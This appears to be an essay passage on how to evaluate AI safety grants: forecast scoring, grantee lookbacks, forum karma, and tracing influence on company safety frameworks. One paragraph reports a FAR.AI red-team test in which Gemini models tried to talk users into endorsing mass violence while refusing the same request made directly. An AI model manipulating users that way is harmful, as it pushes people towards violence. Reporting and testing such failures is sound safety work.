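Resolution measures how far the groups' rates are from the overall rate, and it is subtracted because a bigger spread is better. Only 11% of the predictions in the 0–10% group came true, which is 40 points below the overall 51% and gives a squared difference of 0.16. In the 40–50% group, the gap is under 6 points and the squared difference is 0.003. The average over all 743 predictions is 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. The 44 predictions in the lowest group account for about a quarter of the resolution, and the 251 in the two middle groups account for well under a tenth. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting events into two equal groups, one in which 69% came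 true and one in which 31% did.

So the grantmakers judged their own uncertainty roughly right, but they could not separate future successes from failures very well. Prieto reports Muehlhauser's explanation that people can improve their calibration through practice and reflection, but improving resolution takes research into each question, which busy grantmakers weren't doing. Untrained volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament scored 0.21 in their first year, and users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, averaged 0.150. Neither is a fair comparison, because those forecasters faced different questions and could update their answers.

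Predictions about events several years away were about as accurate as those about the near future. This is somewhat encouraging for AI safety, where results take a long time, but few predictions looked ahead four years or more, and Prieto suspected that grantmakers made long-range predictions only where they felt confident. He also saw no sign that the organisation's predictions were becoming more accurate over time, although getting better at predicting was one of the main reasons for making them.

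Prieto's figures cover everything Open Philanthropy funded, including farm animal welfare and global health. A quarter of its programme areas scored 0.25 or worse, and he does not say whether AI was one of them.

### Who kept the score

The person who made each prediction usually scored it too, because she was the one in touch with the grantee. She could choose events that were easy to predict and give herself the benefit of the doubt when the result was ambiguous, perhaps without noticing. In the slides, Prieto says this possibility scared him, especially if people began to treat the scores as a target.

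The other weakness is that many predictions had not been scored as true or false. Of the 1,345 that had come due by March 2022, 487 were overdue for scoring, mostly because Open Philanthropy waited until a grant came up for renewal. Staff had marked another 115 as "not assessed" because they were too vague, would have taken too long to check, or depended on a condition that never came about. A further 57 predictions had no end date.

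In total, 602 of the 1,345 predictions, or 45%, are missing from the results. If they had averaged 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, the overall Brier score would rise from 0.217 to about 0.232, and the modest advantage over that baseline would shrink by almost half. Nobody knows whether the missing predictions were more or less accurate than the rest. Grants up for renewal may well have gone better than average, but that doesn't mean the predictions about them were more accurate.

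The obvious remedy is to have someone else score the predictions. Prieto saw three obstacles to bringing in outsiders: much of the information is confidential, the predictions make little sense without background, and a demanding stranger could damage the relationship with a grantee. These are good reasons not to hand over all the scoring, but they matter less if a colleague from another team scores a random sample of 50 overdue predictions. That would be enough to reveal a large difference from those already scored.

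Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published a newer accuracy review. It says its grantmakers still often make such predictions, but its separate fund for supporting forecasting elsewhere has been inactive since 30 March 2026.

### GiveWell's forecasts and what replaced them

GiveWell, which researches global health charities and directs donations to them, did a similar exercise on a smaller scale. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 forecasts that had resolved out of 660 its staff made between 2021 and 2023. Events they thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than predicted, and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. Forecasts in the 10–20% group averaged 17%, but 25% of the events happened. Open Philanthropy's results show a similar tendency at the extremes, so a funder without a track record might reasonably move its very high and very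 low forecasts a little towards the middle.

GiveWell's staff thought the practical lessons from their forecasts mattered more than the forecasts' accuracy. They and their grantees were often too optimistic about timing, and some forecasts came due before anyone had done the work needed to score them. In January 2022 they gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 their best estimate would be that a water chlorination programme was at least "6x to 8x" as cost-effective as giving people cash. By that April they had not updated the estimate because they lacked new data. The threshold was also a range, so it is unclear how they would have scored an estimate of 7x.

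GiveWell planned to repeat the review every year, but no later one appears to be public. It has focused on "lookbacks", which compare a grant's results in detail with the estimates made before it. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes GiveWell's lookback on a $17 million grant for cash incentives to vaccinate children in Nigeria. GiveWell had predicted that the grant would prevent around 4,000 deaths, and now thinks it prevented around 8,000, mainly because enrolling each child cost about half as much as expected. Without the original estimate, GiveWell would have known that the programme went well, but not that its model had been wrong by a factor of two.

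The lookback on the chlorination programme shows the risk of relying on a grantee's own data. Only about a third as many people were using the chlorine as GiveWell had estimated. The grantee's routine monitoring had shown much higher use, and GiveWell's staff became suspicious only because an unrelated study in Kenya, which GiveWell had also funded, covered some of the same areas. They believe most of the discrepancy came from the grantee's data collectors not following the written procedure. Even with a clear, dated prediction, scoring it from the grantee's reports could easily have made the programme look like a success.

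Even good data may leave the grant's effect in doubt. GiveWell also paid for advice to Tanzania's government on treating childhood pneumonia, and the share of clinics stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%. But GiveWell acknowledges that the government was already working towards this. A prediction that the share would reach 90% would have come true without showing how much the advice contributed. So it is worth also recording a forecast of what will happen if the funder turns the grant down.

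### FutureSearch's 54 forecasts

In July 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, used it to forecast the results of 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors. The proposals ranged from technical research to journalism and political campaigning, with funding goals from $50,000 to $2.9 million. For each one, the tool estimated the chance of success if a donor gave none, part or all of the money still needed, which made 54 forecasts. It ran an average of 78 searches per proposal. The exercise cost $57, or about a dollar per forecast, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*.

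Each of the three forecasts predicts what would happen if the donor made a particular decision. Fully funded projects succeed more often partly because funders pick promising ones, so their success rate overstates what the money does. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a forum post by an employee of the company, explains that the tool is meant to exclude this effect. The $0 forecast also accounts for the chance that other donors step in.

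To compare such different projects, FutureSearch needed one kind of outcome, and chose uptake. The general question was whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor would take a costly and publicly documented action that staked something on the project's new work. Only work produced after 1 August 2026 counts. Passing citations and attention on social media do not. The definition is stricter than the usual sense of uptake, which covers any documented use by someone outside the project, and FutureSearch then turned it into a specific test for each proposal. Four of the results were:

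| Proposal | Test, by the end of 2028 | Full ask | Chance at $0 | Chance if fully funded | Ask per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (campaigning) | 250 parliamentarians outside the US listed on its statements | $1M | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| AI Safety Camp (training) | Recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| Transluce (technical tools) | Two leading AI companies or government institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96M | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |
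| Tarbell Center (AI journalism) | Two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |

The last column is the amount requested divided by the gain in probability. ControlAI's $1 million raises its chance of passing its test by 31 percentage points, at about $32,000 per point. AI Safety Camp's $50,000 raises its chance by 10 points, at $5,000 per point. Tarbell is by far the most likely to pass its test, but it would probably pass without the donor, so the money changes little.

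The tool's written reasons are in some ways more useful than its numbers. ControlAI advertises more than 125 supporters in the British parliament and more than 30 in the Canadian one. The tool counted only sitting members listed by name and put the true starting point at 120 to 130 across both parliaments, so the group needs about four new signatures a month. Another proposal asked for $589,000 for Timaeus, a research group, and the forecast rose by only 3 points, partly because Timaeus has merged into Resolution, a large new alignment organisation, as FutureSearch notes in its rationale. A donor working from the old fundraising page could have missed the merger.

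### Why the cheapest point is not the best grant

AI Safety Camp's points cost less than a sixth as much as ControlAI's, but the two groups' points are on different tests. On these figures, ControlAI is the better buy if 250 parliamentary signatures are worth more than about six and a half times as much as two adopted camp projects. FutureSearch offers no view on whether they are, and says that the order of its list does not imply worthiness.

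The gain also depends on the threshold. It would have been close to zero if the test for ControlAI had been 140 signatures, which it would presumably have reached at any level of funding, or 1,000, which it would have missed at every level. The price per point also depends on how much the donor gives. The first $250,000 for ControlAI raises its chance from 39% to 54%, at about $17,000 per point, while the remaining $750,000 adds 16 points at about $47,000 each. For a donor with $250,000, the relevant price is $17,000 per point.

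All of this assumes the forecasts are accurate, which is open to some doubt. As a check, FutureSearch gave the same questions about three of the proposals to Claude Code, Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding agent. For Transluce, the two systems gave similar chances without a donation, 21% and 25%. For ControlAI, Claude Code answered 55% where FutureSearch had 39%, apparently because it took the group's own supporter counts at face value. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which is developing ways to prove how a company trained an AI model, Claude Code answered 28% where FutureSearch had 11%. Claude Code had found favourable evidence that FutureSearch's specialised tool had missed: the lab's head sits on a scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI law, and enforcement of the relevant rules was about to begin.

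That is a disagreement of 17 points, and for 12 of the 18 proposals the whole estimated gain from full funding is 17 points or less. The estimated gains may be more reliable than this suggests, because an error in the starting chance could raise all three forecasts for a proposal together and leave the gain about right. But a donor shouldn't give much weight to the difference between a gain of 10 points and one of 13. FutureSearch says its tool has beaten the leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions, but it has an interest in saying so, and those questions were not necessarily about grants.

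Requiring public proof also favours some kinds of work over others. FutureSearch left out projects that didn't suit its question, such as a community workspace and a debate show meant to raise awareness. Transluce needs companies to name its tools in official documents, which institutions rarely do for outside work, so its score could stay low even if engineers at every leading company used the tools daily. Open Philanthropy had a similar problem with Brier scores, which give a prediction that a grantee will hire a communications person the same weight as one that a law will pass. Prieto points out that an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance. If a funder rewarded its staff for good scores, they would have an incentive to predict hires rather than laws.

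None of the FutureSearch questions will resolve in full before the end of 2028, although a project could pass its test earlier. Once they resolve, anyone will be able to check the forecasts for the funding each project actually received, though 18 results are too few to say much about the tool's calibration. The predicted gains from funding can't be checked the same way. ControlAI will either get the donor's $1 million or not, so at least one of the two forecasts behind its 31-point gain will never have a result to compare it with.

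## Finding what grantees produced outside journals

Nobody can score a prediction about a grant without finding out what the grantee did. For journal articles, an index does much of this work. For forum posts, videos, software and community groups, an evaluator has to go looking, one grant at a time:

1. List every grant in a chosen period, with its amount and stated purpose, before looking up any results.
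2. Search for each grantee and project by name on search engines, forums, code repositories and professional profiles, and spend about the same time on each.
3. Ask the grantees what they produced and who used it, including those who left no trace online.
4. Rate the results against the original purpose, and list unexpected results separately.
5. If neither the search nor the grantee gives an answer, mark the grant "unknown" and keep it in the totals.

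AI tools like FutureSearch's have made the searching cheap, but asking grantees still takes people's time, so evaluators are tempted to skip it.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

The best public example is Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere, a researcher who works on estimation, took the fund's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. For each one he did a brief search of Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He wanted 80% of the value of a full evaluation for 20% of the time, and he contacted few people. He sorted 23 grants into five groups:

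| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

One grant in the top group gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about how to get AI systems to do what people intend. His videos averaged about 20,000 views when the fund made the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so not all the credit belongs to the fund, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He acknowledged that it matters more whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider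 change in society. View counts can't show that, so the rating describes only the grant's output.

Another grant gave $50,000 to a community hub in Moscow whose website was in Russian. This time Sempere wrote to the organiser, who told him that the grant had kept the hub open until 2020, when it became financially independent, and that the hub had since moved online and was running 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, largely on the organiser's word.

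When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, Sempere replied that he had judged each grant by whether the grantee achieved the purpose in the fund's published rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He had not seen the applications, so he had to guess some of what the fund had expected. A dated forecast from the grantmaker would have removed much of the guesswork.

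### How six unknown grants change the success rate

Let *S* be the money in grants that met or beat expectations ($325,750), *U* the money in grants with very little information ($287,900) and *T* the total ($803,650). The share of money that went to successful grants is then:

- *S* / *T* = 40.5%, if every unknown grant failed
- *S* / (*T* − *U*) = 63%, if the evaluator leaves the unknown grants out
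- (*S* + *U*) / *T* = 76%, if every unknown grant succeeded

A critic of the fund could quote the lowest of these figures, and a supporter the highest. Counting grants instead of dollars narrows the range to between 48% and 74%, because the unknown grants were larger on average, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000 for the others. Sempere also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. If they are counted as unknown, the dollar range widens to between 33% and 81%.

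The middle figure assumes that the unknown grants did as well as the rest, which is probably too generous, since someone who produced nothing is harder to find online than someone who produced a lot. The lowest figure is too harsh. Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure, but when he followed up on some of the silent grantees, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. My best guess is somewhat below 63%, but sending six emails would have narrowed the range better than reasoning about it.

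Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found intuitively disappointing. That seems low, since 11 of the 23 grants in his table met or beat expectations even if all six with unknown outcomes failed. One commenter thought results this positive meant the fund was taking too few risks. The table doesn't show which view is right, because its top category has no upper limit. One of the six grants in that category could have produced almost all the value, and the other five might have beaten only modest expectations.

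### When finding nothing means failure

In 2024 another outsider searched the EA Funds grants database and picked out a $100,000 grant that the Long-Term Future Fund had approved in July 2022. It went to a small games company for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of designing an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years after the approval, the outsider could find no mention of the game except on the fund's website. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, and had since abandoned it.

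This time the outsider was right. The manager who had evaluated the application agreed that the developer didn't seem to have done much with the money and that the grant was a bad one in retrospect, although a game might still come out. The manager probably wouldn't make the grant again, but regarded this as the usual result of funding an early-stage project. A colleague believed that the developer had worked the promised hours, which the public record could not have shown. Whether the developer did so is more relevant to judging the developer's honesty than to judging whether the grant worked.

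A failed search was better evidence here than it was for Sempere's silent grantees, because a game has to be public to do its job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all grants succeed, that failed grants leave no trace, and that a brief search misses 5% of successful games but 50% of successful salary grants. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the grant succeeded is

- for a game: (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%
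- for a salary grant: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 33%

Before searching, an evaluator should write down where a successful result would appear. If it would appear in a company's internal documents, an empty search is weak evidence that the grant produced nothing.

The reviewer reported finding numerous other cases, many of them worse, including independent researchers whose proposals had not led to published papers. But the reviewer didn't list or count them, and a missing paper is weak evidence of failure in a field that publishes so much on forums. One striking case out of hundreds can't establish a failure rate, which is why all the grants need to be listed first.

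Even a finished game might have been hard to evaluate. In the discussion that followed, two people who worked on the fund disagreed about the effect of *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 game that drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. The player is an AI that makes paperclips. One of the two knew of nobody who had taken up technical safety work because of the game, and estimated its traceable long-term effect at about zero. The other knew several people who had first encountered safety ideas through it, and guessed that it would have been worth at least $100,000. A survey asking safety researchers how they first heard of the subject might have helped settle this.

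### What grantees say about themselves

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), relied more on asking his grantees. He had given out about $3 million in two rounds of grants, announced in late 2021 and early 2024, for projects ranging from AI safety to kidney donation. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) gives the grantees' answers along with his comments.

Of the 73 entries, 17 contain no new update from the grantee. These were 13 of the 40 entries in the older round and 4 of the 33 in the newer one, which suggests that asking early gets more updates, although the two groups of grantees may also differ in other ways. A missing update was again weak evidence of failure, since many grantees said that the request had gone to their spam folder. Alexander could still add information from public sources for about ten of the 17. One person he had funded to get started in AI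 safety was now running a university group on the subject in Buenos Aires. Another grantee, a journal for unconventional research, had published two dozen articles and then closed. He searched for information on two others and found nothing.

A funder can also miss a public success. One of Alexander's grantees set up a project to repeat new psychology experiments, which completed 11 replications and received press coverage. Alexander had paid for the project and tried to follow its founder's work, but he had not noticed that it had been running for years.

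Self-reports can also correct a mistaken impression of failure. Two grantees had returned their money, one because the research turned out to need more work than the grant could cover. An evaluator who only searched for output would have found none and counted both grants as entirely wasted. Other results are harder to classify. Alexander had funded a campaign for a new voting method in Seattle. The city council put a rival proposal on the ballot, apparently to defeat it, and voters narrowly passed the rival instead. He couldn't say whether this counted as a success. Under the procedure above, the grant failed at its stated purpose, and the rival reform is an unexpected result to judge separately.

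Asking grantees what they achieved favours those who are better at describing their achievements. Alexander was most impressed by the lobbying groups, then wondered whether lobbyists are just good at sounding successful. Scientists sent him published papers, but he found it hard to tell whether anything useful had changed because of them. The organisations' claims might all be true, but GiveWell's chlorination programme shows what can happen when nobody checks. A simple safeguard is to ask each grantee to name one person outside the project who used the work, and then write to that person.

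### Votes and the LessWrong review

A grantee's forum posts are usually easier to find than to judge. The quickest measure is karma, the total of readers' votes for and against a post. It shows how much people liked the post when it appeared, but it is hard to compare across years or subjects. A commenter on *What past highly upvoted posts are overrated today* points out that every LessWrong vote used to count as 1, whereas a vote can now count for up to 15. EA Forum staff also noticed that the forum's ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all about the effective altruism community, a subject on which every reader can have an opinion. Forty points for a technical post that only 100 people could follow may be a better sign of quality than 200 for an essay on how the community should behave.

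LessWrong also has a slower test. Every winter its users reassess posts from the year before, and LessWrong describes this as something like its own peer review. The delay is meant to let the excitement fade and the flaws come to light. The most recent review whose results are public began in December 2025 and covered posts from 2024. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the post that announced it, sets out three stages:

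1. Users nominate posts by voting on how important they were. Stronger votes cost disproportionately more: a vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, strength 4 costs 10 and strength 9 costs 45. Each user has 500 points, enough for 11 votes of strength 9.
2. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of discussion, in which users write reviews. The announcement asks them to be concrete. It is more useful to say that a post changed one's plans, and how, than to call it great.
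3. Posts with at least one review go to a final vote, and about 50 of them enter a permanent "best of" collection.

According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, users wrote 4,826 posts that year. They nominated 671, of which 196 received at least one review and a positive total. The final 50 were about 1% of all the posts. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports 6,264 posts, of which 662 were nominated, 209 reviewed and 50 chosen.

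A place in the final 50 is good evidence that other people in the field valued a post. Absence from the list is very weak evidence against a post, because more than 4,000 of the 2024 posts were never nominated and the review provides no information about them. Most grantees' posts will probably be among those.

### How well early votes predict later reviews

The available figures are rough but agree fairly well. After LessWrong's first review, which covered posts from 2018, a user compared karma with review votes for about 75 posts. The correlation was 0.36 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one), or 0.43 without one post that people had voted down because of its author. The relationship was reasonably clear up to about 150 karma and much less clear above it.

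The EA Forum held a similar exercise for everything published before 2021. The announcement, *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review*, makes the same distinction between a post's initial popularity and what it achieved over its lifetime. Young (2022), in *Karma Police*, compared the review's top 150 posts with the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47, but over half of the review's entries did not appear in the karma list at all. Young gave each of these an arbitrary rank of 1,000, so the correlation depends partly on that choice, and he warned that the work might contain errors.

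If a correlation of 0.47 between early votes and review results held for posts in general, and both measures followed a bell curve, a post in the top half by early votes would have about a 66% chance of being in the top half at review. That is better than chance, but not reliable enough to rank three posts by the same grantee. Some of the correlation also has nothing to do with quality, because the same people vote both times and can only nominate posts they have seen, which more often have high karma.

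The difference is clearest among very popular posts. *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents*, an article about betting on the results, counts 364 posts from 2024 with at least 100 karma. There were about 50 places, so at most 14% of these posts could be chosen, and fewer if some places went to posts with lower scores. The author found it easy to predict that fundraising appeals, an obituary and April Fools' jokes would not be chosen, because people had liked them for reasons that would not last. The author also expected this of a list of 45 project ideas for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but thought it was a good post for the right reader. A funder might be delighted with such a list if three newcomers each took up a project from it.

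Karma can also be compared with one careful reader's judgement. Sempere had estimated the value of the first ten winners of an EA Forum prize, and Grilo (2022), in *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?*, compared eight of his estimates with the posts' karma. The correlation was again about 0.4, but with so few posts it could easily have arisen by chance (*p* ≈ 0.3). Grilo also used the estimates to predict karma from value. The predicted karma of a good blog post was less than half a point higher than that of a thoughtful comment, although the post is ten times as valuable on Sempere's scale. Grilo called the predictions quite poor, and they don't support the idea that a post with twice the karma is twice as valuable.

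### A small community judging itself

Only 94 people wrote reviews of the 2024 posts, and 363 voted. The official result gives more weight to the votes of established users. A commenter on the announcement worried that very active users gain a further advantage, because few others have read enough posts to spend all their points. One author, Joe Carlsmith, took 6 of the 50 places, including first. With so few voters, a modest number of admirers can have a large effect on the result, though he may well have deserved those places.

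The choice of voters can change the winner. In the review of posts from 2020, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 finished far ahead overall, but the clear winner among AI Alignment Forum users was a report on when to expect advanced AI. For a safety grant, the Forum users' opinion is probably more relevant, although they are a smaller group and share more assumptions.

The rules also discourage some criticism. A post needs a review to reach the final vote, so criticizing an unreviewed post can help it advance. Another commenter objected that the process is designed to find good posts, with no serious effort to find popular ones that were wrong. LessWrong's staff replied that anyone can find those by comparing the most upvoted posts with the final results. They also display a critical review beside a winning post if the review earns at least 10 karma, which is a sensible partial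 remedy.

A harder problem for a funder is that voters, authors and grantmakers often know each other. Oliver Habryka helped run the Long-Term Future Fund when it made the grants that Sempere studied, and also led the team behind LessWrong. If a grantmaker funds a writer after admiring her posts, and the same circle of readers later votes for her next one, their approval is not independent evidence that the grant was a good idea, even if everyone votes honestly. People who share a mistaken view of what matters in AI safety could keep rewarding each other's work for years.

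An evaluator can rely less on forum karma by paying two specialists to read the posts, at least one of whom doesn't take part in the forum. They should read each post without seeing its author's name or karma, and say what is new in it, whether it is correct and who could use it. Their reasons are more useful than another score, though they will sometimes disagree and may guess who wrote specialised work.

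The strongest evidence is that someone used the post. Another researcher may have run the experiment it proposed, or a course may have put it on a reading list. The evaluator can start with links to the post but has to open them, because they can be as casual as citations. The LessWrong reviews can also help, because some reviewers describe exactly how a post changed their work. Checking all this for the newcomer with six months' salary and three posts might take a day. If a stranger spent two months building on one of her posts, that is probably her best result, even if the post's 25 karma is the lowest of the three.

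## Tracing influence inside AI companies and governments

Researchers who build on a forum post usually link to it, but an AI company that takes up the same idea doesn't have to say where it came from, and may have commercial or legal reasons not to. Outside groups often advise companies and officials in confidence, so a grantee may be unable to tell even its funder what changed. Good ideas also tend to have several advocates. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists nine practices for AI companies, drew on research institutes, academics, companies and civil society, and any of them could claim some of the credit.

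### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence an evaluator can hope to find, from weakest to strongest, is:

1. a claim by the grantee or its funder
2. a private confirmation from someone at the company or agency
3. a named mention in an official document, such as the safety report (or "system card") that companies publish with a new model
4. a changed practice whose timing and wording match the grantee's work.

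In *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, describes a test by FAR.AI. The test found that Google's Gemini models would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, although they refused the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account is unusually specific, but it comes from a funder explaining why it directed $500,000 to the team. Founders Pledge also notes that Google is the only major company whose published framework tracks manipulation, so Google may have been planning such tests anyway.

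A Google engineer could confirm in private that the disclosure prompted the work. A comment like "they were very helpful" may be mere politeness, so the evaluator should write down the engineer's role, the date and exactly what changed, even if none of it can be published. If Google named FAR.AI in a safety report, anyone could check the mention, but it would prove only that Google knew of the work. It would be more convincing if Google's tests closely resembled FAR.AI's and Gemini improved on the topics FAR.AI had tested but not on similar ones, because a general effort to make Gemini safer would probably have improved both.

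The order has exceptions. Two organisations can produce matching work because both borrowed from a third, and in that case a detailed private account is stronger evidence than the match.

### Docent's disappearance from the safety reports

Transluce, one of the labs in the FutureSearch forecasts, makes a tool called Docent for searching AI agents' long transcripts. Anthropic mentioned Docent in its safety report for Claude 4. FutureSearch found that, as of the summer of 2026, no later report on a flagship model from Anthropic or OpenAI had mentioned any Transluce tool, although Transluce claims that Docent is widely used.

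Anthropic may still use Docent but no longer name it. It may have switched to another tool, since the UK AI Security Institute has released a similar one, Inspect Scout, for free. Or the Claude 4 work may have been a one-off trial. Even if several reports don't mention Docent, we can't tell which explanation is right, because a company that decided not to list its tools would leave Docent out of all of them.

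Transluce's usage records might show whether Anthropic still uses Docent. Steady traffic would suggest that it does, a fall after some alternative appeared would suggest that it switched, and a short burst around Claude 4 would suggest that it used Docent only for that release. Transluce could share these records with an evaluator in confidence, unless users run their own copies and leave no records with it. A switch to Inspect Scout might still count partly in Transluce's favour, if the institute built that tool after seeing what Docent could do. An evaluator would have to ask the institute's engineers, since a resemblance between the tools doesn't show where the idea came from.

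### Contribution analysis and process tracing

Evaluators of government and development programmes have worked on this problem for decades. John Mayne, an evaluator who developed *contribution analysis* in the early 2000s, divided it into six steps, which BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* outlines. Put in terms of a grant, they are roughly:

1. Decide which change to explain, and what part the grant might have played in it.
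2. Set out the theory of change, meaning the chain of events that should lead from the money to the result, along with the assumptions and outside influences at each link.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists for each link.
4. Write down the story so far and look for its weakest points.
5. Collect new evidence on those points.
6. Revise the story, and repeat if necessary.

TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, quotes a rule that evaluators can stop once they have confirmed that the steps happened and accounted for the other major influences. It is then reasonable to conclude that the programme was "a contributory cause". For a grant, this means that it helped produce the result, but the evaluator still doesn't know how much of the result would be missing without it.

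The danger is that a patient evaluator can write a plausible story about almost any grant. *Process tracing*, a method from political science, makes this harder. The researcher looks inside a single case for the traces that each possible explanation should have left, and asks which traces would be surprising under the others. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, combined the two methods, tried them on a teaching programme meant to improve girls' results at school, and judged the combination better than either method alone. The underlying rule is Bayes' theorem:

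odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the grantee had influence) / P(evidence if it had none)

If a grantee shaped a company's policy, the company might publish thanks to it half the time, compared with perhaps 1% of the time if the grantee had no influence. An evaluator who started out 50% sure of the grantee's influence should then be 98% sure after finding published thanks, and still about 34% sure after finding none. Process tracers call this kind of evidence a smoking gun because finding it strongly supports a claim, while its absence is only weak evidence against the claim.

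A "hoop test" can rule out a claim of influence but does little to confirm one. Proof that a grantee never contacted a company would show that it didn't advise that company. But proof of contact adds very little, since an active safety group talks to most of the large AI companies.

### METR and the companies' safety frameworks

METR, a nonprofit called ARC Evals until December 2023, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve AI companies that have published rules for testing their most advanced models and for responding if a model proves dangerous. In it, METR says it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. An organisation's claim about itself is weak evidence, but outsiders can check much of this one in public documents.

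METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes policies in which an AI developer decides in advance which dangerous capabilities its current protections can't handle, how it will test for them, and whether it will pause if a model reaches them before better protections are ready. The developer also sets up ways for outsiders to verify that it is following the policy. METR thanked Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, for much of the content. It also thanked Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier run Open Philanthropy.

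Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had designed the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, as well as of government proposals, and it thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired the policy. Publication dates alone would mislead an evaluator into thinking that METR had imitated Anthropic, because Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September, a week before METR's post.

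There are at least three rivals to the explanation that METR was responsible:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the documents contain |
|---|---|---|
| METR's idea and advice shaped the policies | Thanks to METR, and METR's components in the text | Thanks from Anthropic and Google, none from OpenAI |
| The companies were heading there anyway | Similar plans or rules from before METR's post | An Anthropic plan from March 2023, and an OpenAI–Microsoft board that had reviewed GPT-4 |
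| Governments pushed them | Policies that follow official requests in date and content | An OpenAI statement days before the UK's summit, and a pledge by sixteen companies in 2024 |
| The companies copied one another | References to earlier companies' policies | Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in a Google footnote |

The second explanation is hard to dismiss. In March 2023 Anthropic announced that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate the models. These commitments are the core of a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic published its first one six months later. But ARC Evals was already working with AI companies, and OpenAI had given it early access to GPT-4. Only private drafts and emails from that winter could show who first suggested the idea to whom. Karnofsky's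 marriage to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's co-founders, makes this harder to establish, because their conversations would leave no trace in a published policy.

One of the two forms of government pressure was a set of voluntary commitments that several companies made to the White House in July 2023. OpenAI presented its framework partly as a way of meeting them. The UK list marks six of its nine practices as ones that many companies had accepted that July. "Responsible capability scaling", which means setting thresholds in advance and being ready to pause, is not among the six, so it is unlikely to have come from the White House commitments.

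The UK's own request is a stronger rival explanation, because the government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November. Its list came out on 27 October, a month after METR's post, and the part on scaling has nearly all of METR's components. If officials took them from METR, the request helped to spread METR's idea and is not really a competing explanation. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the government, Anthropic welcomes the government's support for such policies, agrees that they are key, and adds that "this motivated" the publication of its own. "This" could mean the government's support or Anthropic's own belief that the policies are key. The order of publication favours the second reading, although British ministers had been discussing the idea before the list appeared.

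OpenAI's documents offer more indirect evidence of influence. Just before the summit, OpenAI (2023) explained that it had chosen the name "Preparedness Framework" over "Responsible Scaling Policy" because capabilities can jump without much increase in scale. This suggests that it expected readers to know the rejected name. But when OpenAI published the framework in December, it credited only unnamed "other organizations". It had also pointed out that a board it shared with Microsoft already had some features of a responsible scaling policy. The board approved the release of models above a capability threshold but did not decide whether to train them, and METR wanted a policy to cover both decisions.

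The evidence for Google is better. The *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google's AI lab DeepMind issued in May 2024, thanks METR for its expertise. A footnote lists the UK government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI as sources, so some of METR's influence could have reached Google indirectly, through Anthropic.

The evidence that METR contributed is strong for Anthropic, good for Google, only suggestive for OpenAI and weaker for the nine other companies. Sixteen companies promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that pledge is probably the immediate reason for most of the later frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish one, and OpenAI has issued a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European rules. A framework that a company publishes for the first time today is therefore hardly evidence of METR's influence.

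Counting the companies that have adopted safety frameworks doesn't show how much the frameworks are worth, so an evaluator also needs to examine what they commit companies to. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks include safeguards for releasing models, but only nine define capability thresholds and only eight set conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses each company's commitments using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

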